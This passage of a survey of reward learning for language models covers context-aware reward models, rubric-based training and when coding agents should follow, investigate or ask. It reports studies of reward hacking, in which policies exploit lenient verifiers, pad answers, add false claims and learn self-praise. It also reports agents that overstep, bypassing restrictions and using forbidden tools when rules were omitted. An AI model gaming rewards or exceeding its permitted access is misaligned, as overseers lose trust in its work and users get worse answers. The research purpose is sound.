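Pitis and colleagues argue for making the context explicit. Their reward model first settles on a context, such as the reader's profession or a criterion for a good answer, and then judges responses within it. For two responses to prompt x, let Δ be the true difference in expected utility and Δ_z the difference in context z. Hats mark the model's estimates. Their bound on the model's error is

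|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error in estimating how likely each context is, which gets more weight when the choice between responses matters more.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask what a drug does are patients, who prefer a plain answer to a technical one by 2 points, and 30% are doctors, who prefer the technical answer by 3. The true average difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, in favour of the plain answer. A model that estimates both groups' preferences correctly but weights the groups equally gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and picks the technical answer, an error of 1.0. The first sum in the bound is zero and the second is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0, so all of the error comes from the wrong group proportions. If the user's group is known, the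 model can give doctors the technical answer and patients the plain one.

Pitis and colleagues expect the best results when the context is somewhat specific but still applies to many prompts. Without any context, all of the error lies in judging the responses. If the context is as specific as "the preferred response is this one", judging is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the answer.

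The approach needs models that use context. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples, in which each pair of responses comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers the economics of the food industry, and each is better under one of two criteria. Without a criterion, every model was right about half the time, which the design guarantees. With one, a reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 86.7%, and training on such examples raised this to 98.5%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 90.1%. The researchers deliberately made the examples easy to judge once the context was known. The training also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on another set of context-dependent comparisons, which the model hadn't trained on.

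Some models barely used the context. In one test, the criterion asked for bad responses, so a model that followed it should have disagreed with the original labels most of the time. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters agreed with them in 86.5% of cases, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the specially trained model. However, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, the trained model still agreed in 51.8% of cases. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such criteria better.

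A context can also apply to more than one prompt. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. Their reward model predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile and 80.3% with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo instead inferred the profile from a sample of the user's choices, accuracy was 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. Thirty-two choices therefore recovered most of the benefit, but the same language model made the choices and inferred the profiles from them. Real people are probably less consistent and harder to summarise than these simulated users.

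In robotics, a person's underlying preference may stay the same when the context changes. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a person who always puts safety before efficiency. When the stove is hot, the robot's distance from it matters more, although her priorities are the same. The paper's method learns her priorities separately from how each situation changes the importance of different features. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many comparisons as other methods to learn an equally accurate reward.

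### Principles and examples at the time of use

If a reward model can follow a context, developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains one to apply a written principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. The model takes the principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. One principle can cover everything a customer-service chatbot does, unlike a rubric written for each prompt.

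The training data was about 4,000 lists of responses, ranked by language models according to 150 principles. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching these rankings, with larger penalties for reversing two responses of very different quality. The test, RABench, used 50 other principles. Ten language models wrote responses, four judged them, and an algorithm found the order that most judges supported. Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted.

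RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, helped by having been one of the four judges. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%, so RABench partly measures whether a model can recognise a generally good response. By contrast, examples like the pineapple essays can't be ranked without the context.

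Yu and colleagues also used a single principle and 2,000 prompts, with no human comparisons, to change how Qwen3-8B handled sensitive requests. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, without refusing harmless ones. Afterwards the model refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its refusals included something constructive. In a separate experiment, principles worked better when they stated clear priorities and structured rules. A vague principle, like a vague prompt, can be interpreted in several ways, so someone still has to work out in detail what they want.

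People who can't describe a standard may be able to show it with examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the reward model a set of example comparisons and have it judge a new pair by the same standard. The model outputs a probability μ that the first response is better and a number τ that measures how concentrated the evidence is. Together they define a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. If μ is 0.8, raising τ from 5 to 50 reduces the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.06.

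During training, a penalty pulls the distribution towards complete uncertainty, but less strongly as the number of examples grows. At the setting the researchers chose, the loss is lowest at a probability of 92% with one example and 99% with 16, so the model shouldn't become certain from a single comparison. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A fixed reward model trained on the same data scored 70.2% with no examples, so on ordinary judgments the method with 64 examples did about as well as the fixed model.

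Its advantage appears when the standard changes. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels of the examples, the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. When they reversed only some of the labels, the share of reversed verdicts roughly tracked the share of reversed labels, with an average gap of 7.6 percentage points at 64 examples.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained reward models to read a user's past comparisons, then swapped the labels so that the comparisons described someone with opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the originally correct predictions didn't change. The models did use the comparisons, which raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but that model's accuracy on new data was only 53.3%. The models seem to have picked up clues such as the topics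 a user asked about, without connecting them to what the user liked.

Their remedy writes each comparison into a small part of the network:

W_new = W + η · v · (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ

W is a table of weights kept for each user, k₊ and k₋ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the update always preserves which response the user preferred. With this method, swapping the labels changed 77.8% of predictions, and accuracy on the same new data rose to 75.4%. Accuracy on two other benchmarks was 64.0% and 61.3%, so much of a user's taste remains unexplained.

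Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Hong and colleagues used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and examples that shared one clear standard, such as harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used models with at most about 1 billion parameters and simulated users with mixed tastes. The training loss matters too. When Hong and colleagues replaced their loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between the share of reversed labels and the share of reversed verdicts rose from 10 to 26 points with 32 examples on a safety dataset. Anyone who relies on example judgments should probably repeat the label swap, since it takes little effort.

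### Who chooses the context

The 89% figure includes examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers. A reward model that adapts to a doctor will adapt just as readily to someone who wants dangerous advice, unless its developer decides which standards a context may change. Like the veto in the jailbreak experiment, that decision applies to everyone, whatever their preferences.

If the rest is left to users, they may not know what to include. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't write a principle asking for information about it, and her past choices won't reveal an interest in it. Her family's income would be more useful than her stated wishes, but only if the reward model, or whoever designed it, treats income as relevant here. A developer who infers contexts from existing customers, most of them well off, could easily leave hers out. The bound of Pitis and colleagues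 doesn't protect against this, since it takes the list of possible contexts as given.

Some responses, such as a public notice or a shared report, also have to serve many people at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods change who votes but don't by themselves solve the problems of combining votes. But once a model with explicit contexts has a separate score for each group, a developer can choose how to combine the scores, for example by expected utility or Borda count, and can state which rule they chose. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to individual annotators. It represents each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, which requires only a handful of comparisons from a new person, and then combines the individual rewards.

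Part of the disagreement is about values, and no experiment can establish whether a gain of 10 for one student should outweigh a loss of 1 for each of four others. Experiments could measure how much of the disagreement over a prompt comes from different wishes that a short context would resolve, but the existing tests are poorly suited to this. Language models wrote the contexts and labels for the preference-reversal data and produced the rankings in RABench, which people then checked. The users in *Using Context Is Not Enough* were simulated, and the repeated ratings behind the diffusion model's test don't show why people disagreed. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), describing a user's values or preferred style improved accuracy by about 12%, but even the best setting stayed more than 25% below the test's ideal judge.

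A better test would start with people's own prompts and record what each person wanted before showing them any responses. It would compare an averaged score, a distribution and a context-dependent score on the same prompts, and report the results for minority wishes separately. It would also have to measure how much people care. Halpern and colleagues describe two inexpensive sources of evidence. One is the time people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. The other is a second comparison from each annotator. A population that doesn't care and one evenly split between strong opposing views both produce 50–50 votes, but under certain assumptions two linked answers per person are enough to tell them apart. Developers would have to record who gave which answer, which anonymous pooling doesn't do.

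## What happens when a policy optimises an incomplete reward

Even when everyone agrees on what a request means, the reward for it usually leaves something out. Suppose a rubric for "make this report shorter" checks the length and looks for repetition, but doesn't check whether the findings are still there. Before training, the model has no particular tendency to delete findings, so its highest-scoring drafts may well be its best. Training encourages it to delete them, because this is an easy way to shorten a report and the rubric doesn't penalise it. Training on a reward can therefore make a policy worse even if the reward ranked the policy's early drafts correctly.

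### A score that rises and then falls

*Over-optimisation* is training that continues to raise the proxy reward after real quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to judge every stage of training, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

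For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d · (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. By this formula, a policy loses its entire gain when d reaches about 2.7 times the value at which the gold score peaks. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. A KL penalty like InstructGPT's had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

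Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall, because under the paper's assumptions they make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but never reverse it. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve when policies learned directly from comparisons.

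In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model produced the labels and scored the result, so the labels left out nothing that affected the score. An incomplete instruction creates a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mismatch is another source of over-optimisation, which their experiment leaves out.

### Errors in checking the criteria

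Rubrics let researchers study the two sources separately, because they can check the verdict on each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but its verdicts were not used in training.

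Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to accept, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 20, and the whole panel rejects criteria with a weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
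|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the new credit the weak verifier gave was for criteria the policy had not met. The share of mistaken credit rose by a similar amount when the researchers repeated the medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. But this share covers only new credit, and the policy had also improved. By the panel's verdicts, its rubric score in medicine rose from 24.6% to a peak of 37.9%, then fell to 36.0% by the end, a decline the weak verifier's score did not show.

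Some of the 15–21% under the strong verifier may be the panel's mistakes. The estimate is cautious because all three judges must reject a criterion, but the strong verifier matched medical and science experts' grades about as well as the individual judges did.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three kinds of failure:

- Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%). For example, a criterion asks for three symptoms and the verifier accepts two.
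- Treating implicit content as explicit (34.6%). The response recommends a test without giving the reason that the criterion requires, and the verifier fills it in.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The response covers the right topic but doesn't make the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

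A better verifier makes fewer such errors, but it still checks only what the rubric lists. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric covers only the capital, even a perfect verifier will give the response full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions of this kind by having the same three frontier models compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong verifier, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

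| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and responses contained more false claims. The weighting of the rubrics may explain both changes. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The researchers didn't train a policy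 on more balanced rubrics, so the link between the weighting and the changes in responses is plausible but untested.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favoured the original model. Their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No people took part in the comparison. Someone who wants an exhaustive answer might prefer the trained model, but the drop in factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to attribute to personal preference.

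Better verification therefore corrects errors in checking but cannot add a criterion missing from the rubric. It did reduce the decline in quality. In medicine, one judge's overall rating fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong verifier, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. The remaining problem may not show up in an outside test that also uses rubrics. Training with the strong verifier raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 31.6%, but the judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions 0.24 points below the original model's.

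Even a criterion in the rubric may have little effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the reward is a weighted average, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

One remedy is to remove a random selection of the rubric's criteria at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) usually removes 30% or 50% of them. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a neat list because this satisfies the criterion "well-organized". With dropout, the list raises the reward only on steps that include that criterion. At each step, the same criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable.

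The researchers trained with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and tracked quality with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts from other datasets. The table gives the judge's scores, in percent, for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
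| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

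Dropout works less well when two criteria say nearly the same thing. If each has an even chance of removal, both are removed on only a quarter of the steps. On the rest, at least one remains and continues to reward the same trick. Removing similar criteria together improved the results at every model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good responses from bad ones reduced the late medical score to 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training.

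The stronger judge also graded responses against rubrics, so this experiment mainly measures errors in checking. It can't show whether dropout helps with the padding and false claims that the other study found. Dropout randomly selects from the criteria already in a rubric, so it can't add missing ones.

### Noticing when training has gone wrong

A developer who watches only the training reward will not see the peak. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the verifier to study how exploitation starts. They added 0.5 to the reward of any response with a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They also recorded the reward without the bonus, which let them identify when exploitation began.

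The policy exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature the bias favoured was already common in good answers, because training was already reinforcing that feature. Self-praise, which He and colleagues had also seen arise without planting it, took longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8% to 47.4% after training without a bias, but fell to 36.1% after training with a bias towards self-praise.

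The researchers then built an agent that searches the training logs for signs of exploitation. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. By comparing early responses with late ones, it dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which checked each step separately, missed three of the six cases. The agent doesn't propose a repair. The experiment covers only biases in the verifier, because the score without the bonus still came from a rubric.

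Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that requires no outside judge. The policy generates responses given the rubric, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses falls when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward continued to climb. But the policy also learns the rubric's omissions, so this measure would not have detected the decline that appeared only when the judges assessed responses without the rubric.

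### Finding what the reward omits

Filling a gap in a rubric requires evidence from outside the rubric. *Rubric Armor* describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for this evidence before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly, and another checks that the defect is real and serious. A third revises the rubric to catch the defect. The system keeps the revision only if it lowers the bad response's score and a reviewing model approves it. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

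The resulting rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine tests, compared with 74.0% for the next-best method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests), so most of the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists.

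Policies trained on these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by a fraction of a point. They did best on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests they gained less from padding. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track quality during training, so their evidence about over-optimisation is indirect. Their system can also find only defects that a language model recognises.

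An attacker may also fail to anticipate what the policy will do. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore revises criteria during training, in response to the policy's errors. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) goes back to an expert, who can comment on faults that no criterion mentions. Ye and Benton train against a proxy, stop when the expert's score begins to fall, collect new comments and update the proxy.

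Gao and colleagues had predicted, but not tested, a large benefit from this kind of repetition. If α and β stay the same from round to round, their formula implies that a run with one update halfway would have a gain 1.9 times the single run's peak at the distance where the single run has lost its whole gain.

Ye and Benton tested two tasks. In one, a small model wrote short stories, and in the other, a larger one planned experiments in AI alignment. A stronger language model played the expert, and the proxy was a copy of the model being trained. The researchers measured each method's gain as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

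| How the proxy learns from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used to rewrite its grading instructions | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Further training on the expert's comments | 80–100% | 100% |

Rewriting the instructions needed about 50 times fewer expert assessments than direct training for the stories and 30 times fewer for the plans. But on the plans it did no better than the proxy without updates, and nearly all of its benefit came in the first round. This counts against the assumption that each round works as well as the last. Further training worked much better. For stories, it reached about 80% with up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training, and 100% with three times fewer.

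The better method updated the proxy at fixed intervals instead of using the stopping rule, so its success supports collecting fresh comments more than stopping at the right moment. The proxy needed those comments, since training it only on the expert's numerical scores for the stories led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was always available and didn't tire. A human expert could supply criteria that a language model would miss, but might also overlook a problem in a long response.

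### Which views of reward learning this affects

The evidence counts most against the view that developers should write the reward out. The main appeal of that approach was that people could read and correct the criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers got worse even when the criteria were readable and the verifier was fairly accurate. Reward programs have the same weakness, even when they measure a robot's speed and position accurately.

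Defenders of rubrics can reply that a written list is at least easy to repair, as He and colleagues showed by adding criteria against self-praise. They can also argue that the problem is the amount of optimisation. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) used a language model's rubrics to select among five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. This never selected a dishonest answer for the 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The result supports using rubrics to select among a few answers, but the study didn't test full training. A third reply, which concedes that the list isn't enough, is to combine the rubric with a judgment of the whole response. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that such a combination beat either reward alone on chat, science and medical tasks.

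Relying on people's judgments works better because a judge can notice faults that nobody listed, but only if people keep judging the policy's behaviour. Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit a fixed reward model trained on earlier judgments. The results with expert comments support Abramson and colleagues' case for collecting new judgments as the policy changes.

AGILE, which learns its reward from examples of success, offers a partial defence. Its discriminator learns to reject new ways of exploiting the reward as they appear, but it also rejects some correct work. The robot reward models don't adapt in this way while a policy trains, so their mistakes can persist.

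These studies give some support to treating the reward as a hidden quantity. Because the rubric doesn't mention padding, inverse reward design would treat the reward for padding as uncertain and prefer answers that are safe whether or not padding is penalised, provided that one of its candidate rewards penalised it. But none of these studies tested inverse reward design on a language model's rubric.

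Asking the user before training begins can add a missing criterion to the reward, if the user knows about it. But the reward for asking is also a proxy, so Deng and colleagues made their simulated customer stricter.

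## Whether agents should follow, investigate or ask

An agent should follow an instruction when its words state the requirement, investigate when the requirement can be found in the project, and ask when only the user knows it. The shop owner asked for a payment retry without mentioning the double charges, but an agent could have found them by reading the request logs first and avoided the problem. If she had wanted at most three retries and not said so, the agent would have had to ask, because that limit would not have been in the logs.

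### The case for literal execution

An agent that executes an instruction literally makes only the changes the user requested. The main advantage is predictability. The user can check the result against her instruction and doesn't have to find and undo changes based on a wrong guess about what she wanted.

As a control for their experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt that states this policy. It tells the agent to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification, to use the method she proposes, and to leave other defects alone "even when fixing them would improve the project". If a request leaves a detail open, the agent should take the most direct reading. If requests conflict, it should carry out the clear parts and report the rest.

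Agents sometimes overstep when instructions are incomplete. *LHAW* reports that agents cut corners and removed restrictions in such cases. When Huang and colleagues left out the rules about what an agent could access or change, agents completed 77.5% of their tasks but kept to the intended rules in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. The agents had no way to read the missing rules, and the researchers deliberately gave them access to forbidden tools. An agent that followed the request literally could have broken the same rules, since the request didn't prohibit it. To avoid this, agents need a stricter policy of using only the access that the task clearly requires.

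Literal execution also depends on the user knowing what to request, and 56% of the opening instructions in Liu and colleagues' sample of real coding sessions were incomplete. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements, but not all of them at the start, because some became apparent only during the session, for example through errors in the agent's own work. The other 48% apparently had to come from the user.

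### Requirements the project can reveal

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test whether agents can find requirements that the user doesn't know about. Each task has five true requirements, r₁ to r₅, which a program checks. Each equals 1 if the delivered work meets it and 0 otherwise, so the outcome is

U = r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · r₄ · r₅

and a single failure makes it 0. A literal agent's inferred requirements are always the same as the user's stated ones, which may be incomplete or mistaken. Liu and colleagues call an agent *outcome aligned* if it meets all the true requirements while the stated ones are still incomplete.

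The benchmark has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as machine learning experiments. Each comes with a full instruction and a partial one. The partial instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. People checked that this was possible in every task and that no file simply stated the answer.

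When the instruction is partial, the agent can submit its work up to four times. If a submission fails, a simulated owner sees one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and describes it in her next message. She never sees the list of requirements. The researchers tested twelve models, and the table averages the results for the eight frontier models.

| Instruction and prompt | Requirements met, first submission | Requirements met, after up to four | Tasks fully solved, first submission | Tasks fully solved, after up to four |
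|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, followed literally | 36.3% | 56.0% | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| Partial, treated as evidence | 57.4% | 70.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| Full | 91.6% | – | 74.0% | – |

The frontier models could usually do the tasks when given the full instruction, but each model's success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fully solved 64.1% of tasks with the full instruction and 10.9% with the partial one.

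Telling a model to treat the owner's messages as evidence raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points over literal execution. An ordinary user who added this advice to a prompt would probably gain less, because the literal prompt used for comparison explicitly forbids the agent to infer requirements from the project. The score also omits unrequested changes unless they break one of the five requirements, and avoiding such changes is much of the case for literal execution.

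An agent that follows a request literally can fail to meet even the requirement the user states. In one task, the owner wanted a nightly check of server settings that would not raise an alarm when the same settings arrived in a different order. The exact rule for comparing settings was in the project's code. When GPT-5.6-Luna followed the request literally, it met none of the five requirements in any of its four submissions. When it treated the request as evidence, it met one requirement in its first submission and all five by its fourth.

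### Why agents missed the evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in which the agent had been free to investigate. In 72 of them, the main problem was how the agent used evidence:

- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, a test it ran displayed the violation, but it didn't fix it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it.
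- In 10, it adopted the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the question.

Another 24 attempts broke down entirely, for instance by repeating the same action, and more than half of these came from the small open models. The remaining four attempts broke something that had worked before.

The frontier models fixed only 45% of reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. For 84% of the remaining 40%, the same model followed the rule when the full instruction stated it. In one case, the owner reported that a network connection had stayed open after a response ended, but the rule also covered responses that failed or that the program abandoned halfway. An agent that fixed and tested only the reported case would pass its own tests without meeting the full rule.

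Having the agent investigate and write a plan before changing anything didn't help either. None of the three models tested this way solved more tasks, and two solved fewer. They tended to stop investigating too early and then carry out an incomplete plan.

The research tasks were harder, partly because mistakes were less visible. A software error often shows up when the program runs, but an experiment with the wrong control group runs without an error message. With partial instructions, the frontier models achieved 56–81% of their full-instruction score on the software tasks, but only 30–66% on the research tasks.

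### Requirements the user can supply

Other tests give the missing information to a simulated user who shares it if the agent asks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 software bug reports and remove most of the technical detail. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Asking raised success by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened report alone.

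Without that requirement, the models almost never asked questions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model a mix of complete and shortened reports and made questions optional. A neutral prompt allowed the model to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt described asking questions as critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Shortened report, neutral prompt | Complete report, neutral prompt | Shortened report, strong prompt | Complete report, strong prompt |
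|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement made Llama ask more questions, but not more selectively. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, though it was one of the strongest open models at fixing bugs. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they may have missed some that models asked after examining the code for longer.

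The Claude Sonnet models asked the most useful questions because they explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked 6.0 when forced to ask. Investigating and asking therefore work well together. Investigating first also keeps an agent from asking users for details they may not know, such as file locations.

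*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) studied the quality of questions in a simpler setting. It made 2,250 unclear tasks from 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of a set of unclear tasks and 89.0% once it had the missing information. Vague terms lowered success slightly more than missing information did, to 6.7% compared with about 10%. *LHAW* likewise found that a phrase such as "the file" could lead agents to a confident wrong guess, when leaving the reference out might have prompted a question. AM-Bench instead found that missing information lowered success more, so the effect probably depends on how researchers obscure the instruction.

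Li and colleagues told all their agents to ask, so the test doesn't show whether they would ask unprompted. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical conditions, on average by turn 1.5 of the conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average by turn 2.4. It often asked about one detail, waited for the answer, and only then identified another gap. To penalise late recovery, the researchers divide the credit for each recovered condition by log₂(turn + 1), so a condition is worth 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

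### How often to interrupt

Questions are more disruptive during a long task, because the user may be busy and the work may have to wait. *LHAW* tested agents on 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks. The agents could question a simulated user but didn't have to. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, for tasks requiring various online tools and for code repair.

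| Model and type of task | Attempts with a question | Solved without a user | Solved with a user available | Solved with the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, online tools | 97% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, online tools | 73% | 39% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, online tools | 50% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2, code repair | 81% | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code repair | 11% | 79% | 79% | 96% |
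| Gemini 3 Flash, code repair | 0% | 73% | 72% | 87% |

The same model could ask constantly in one setting and rarely in another. GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking but needed many questions. On the online-tool tasks, both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 improved by 32 points, but Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as many questions.

Some of those questions were avoidable. In 70 of the 285 tasks, the agents used to check the benchmark had reliably inferred the missing information. The number of questions Sonnet 4.5 asked also depended on how the prompt described the user. When the prompt described someone waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and its average progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 points. When it described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and improved by 16.7 points. The model got about two thirds of the improvement with fewer than half the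 questions, so the first questions helped more on average than the later ones.

### The software around the model

How often a model asks for clarification also depends on its *harness*, the software that assembles its context and carries out its actions. Huang and colleagues tested five models with each of four harnesses. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with each of the other three. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw.

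Nobody answered these requests, so the researchers estimated what an answer would have achieved. For each run, they calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

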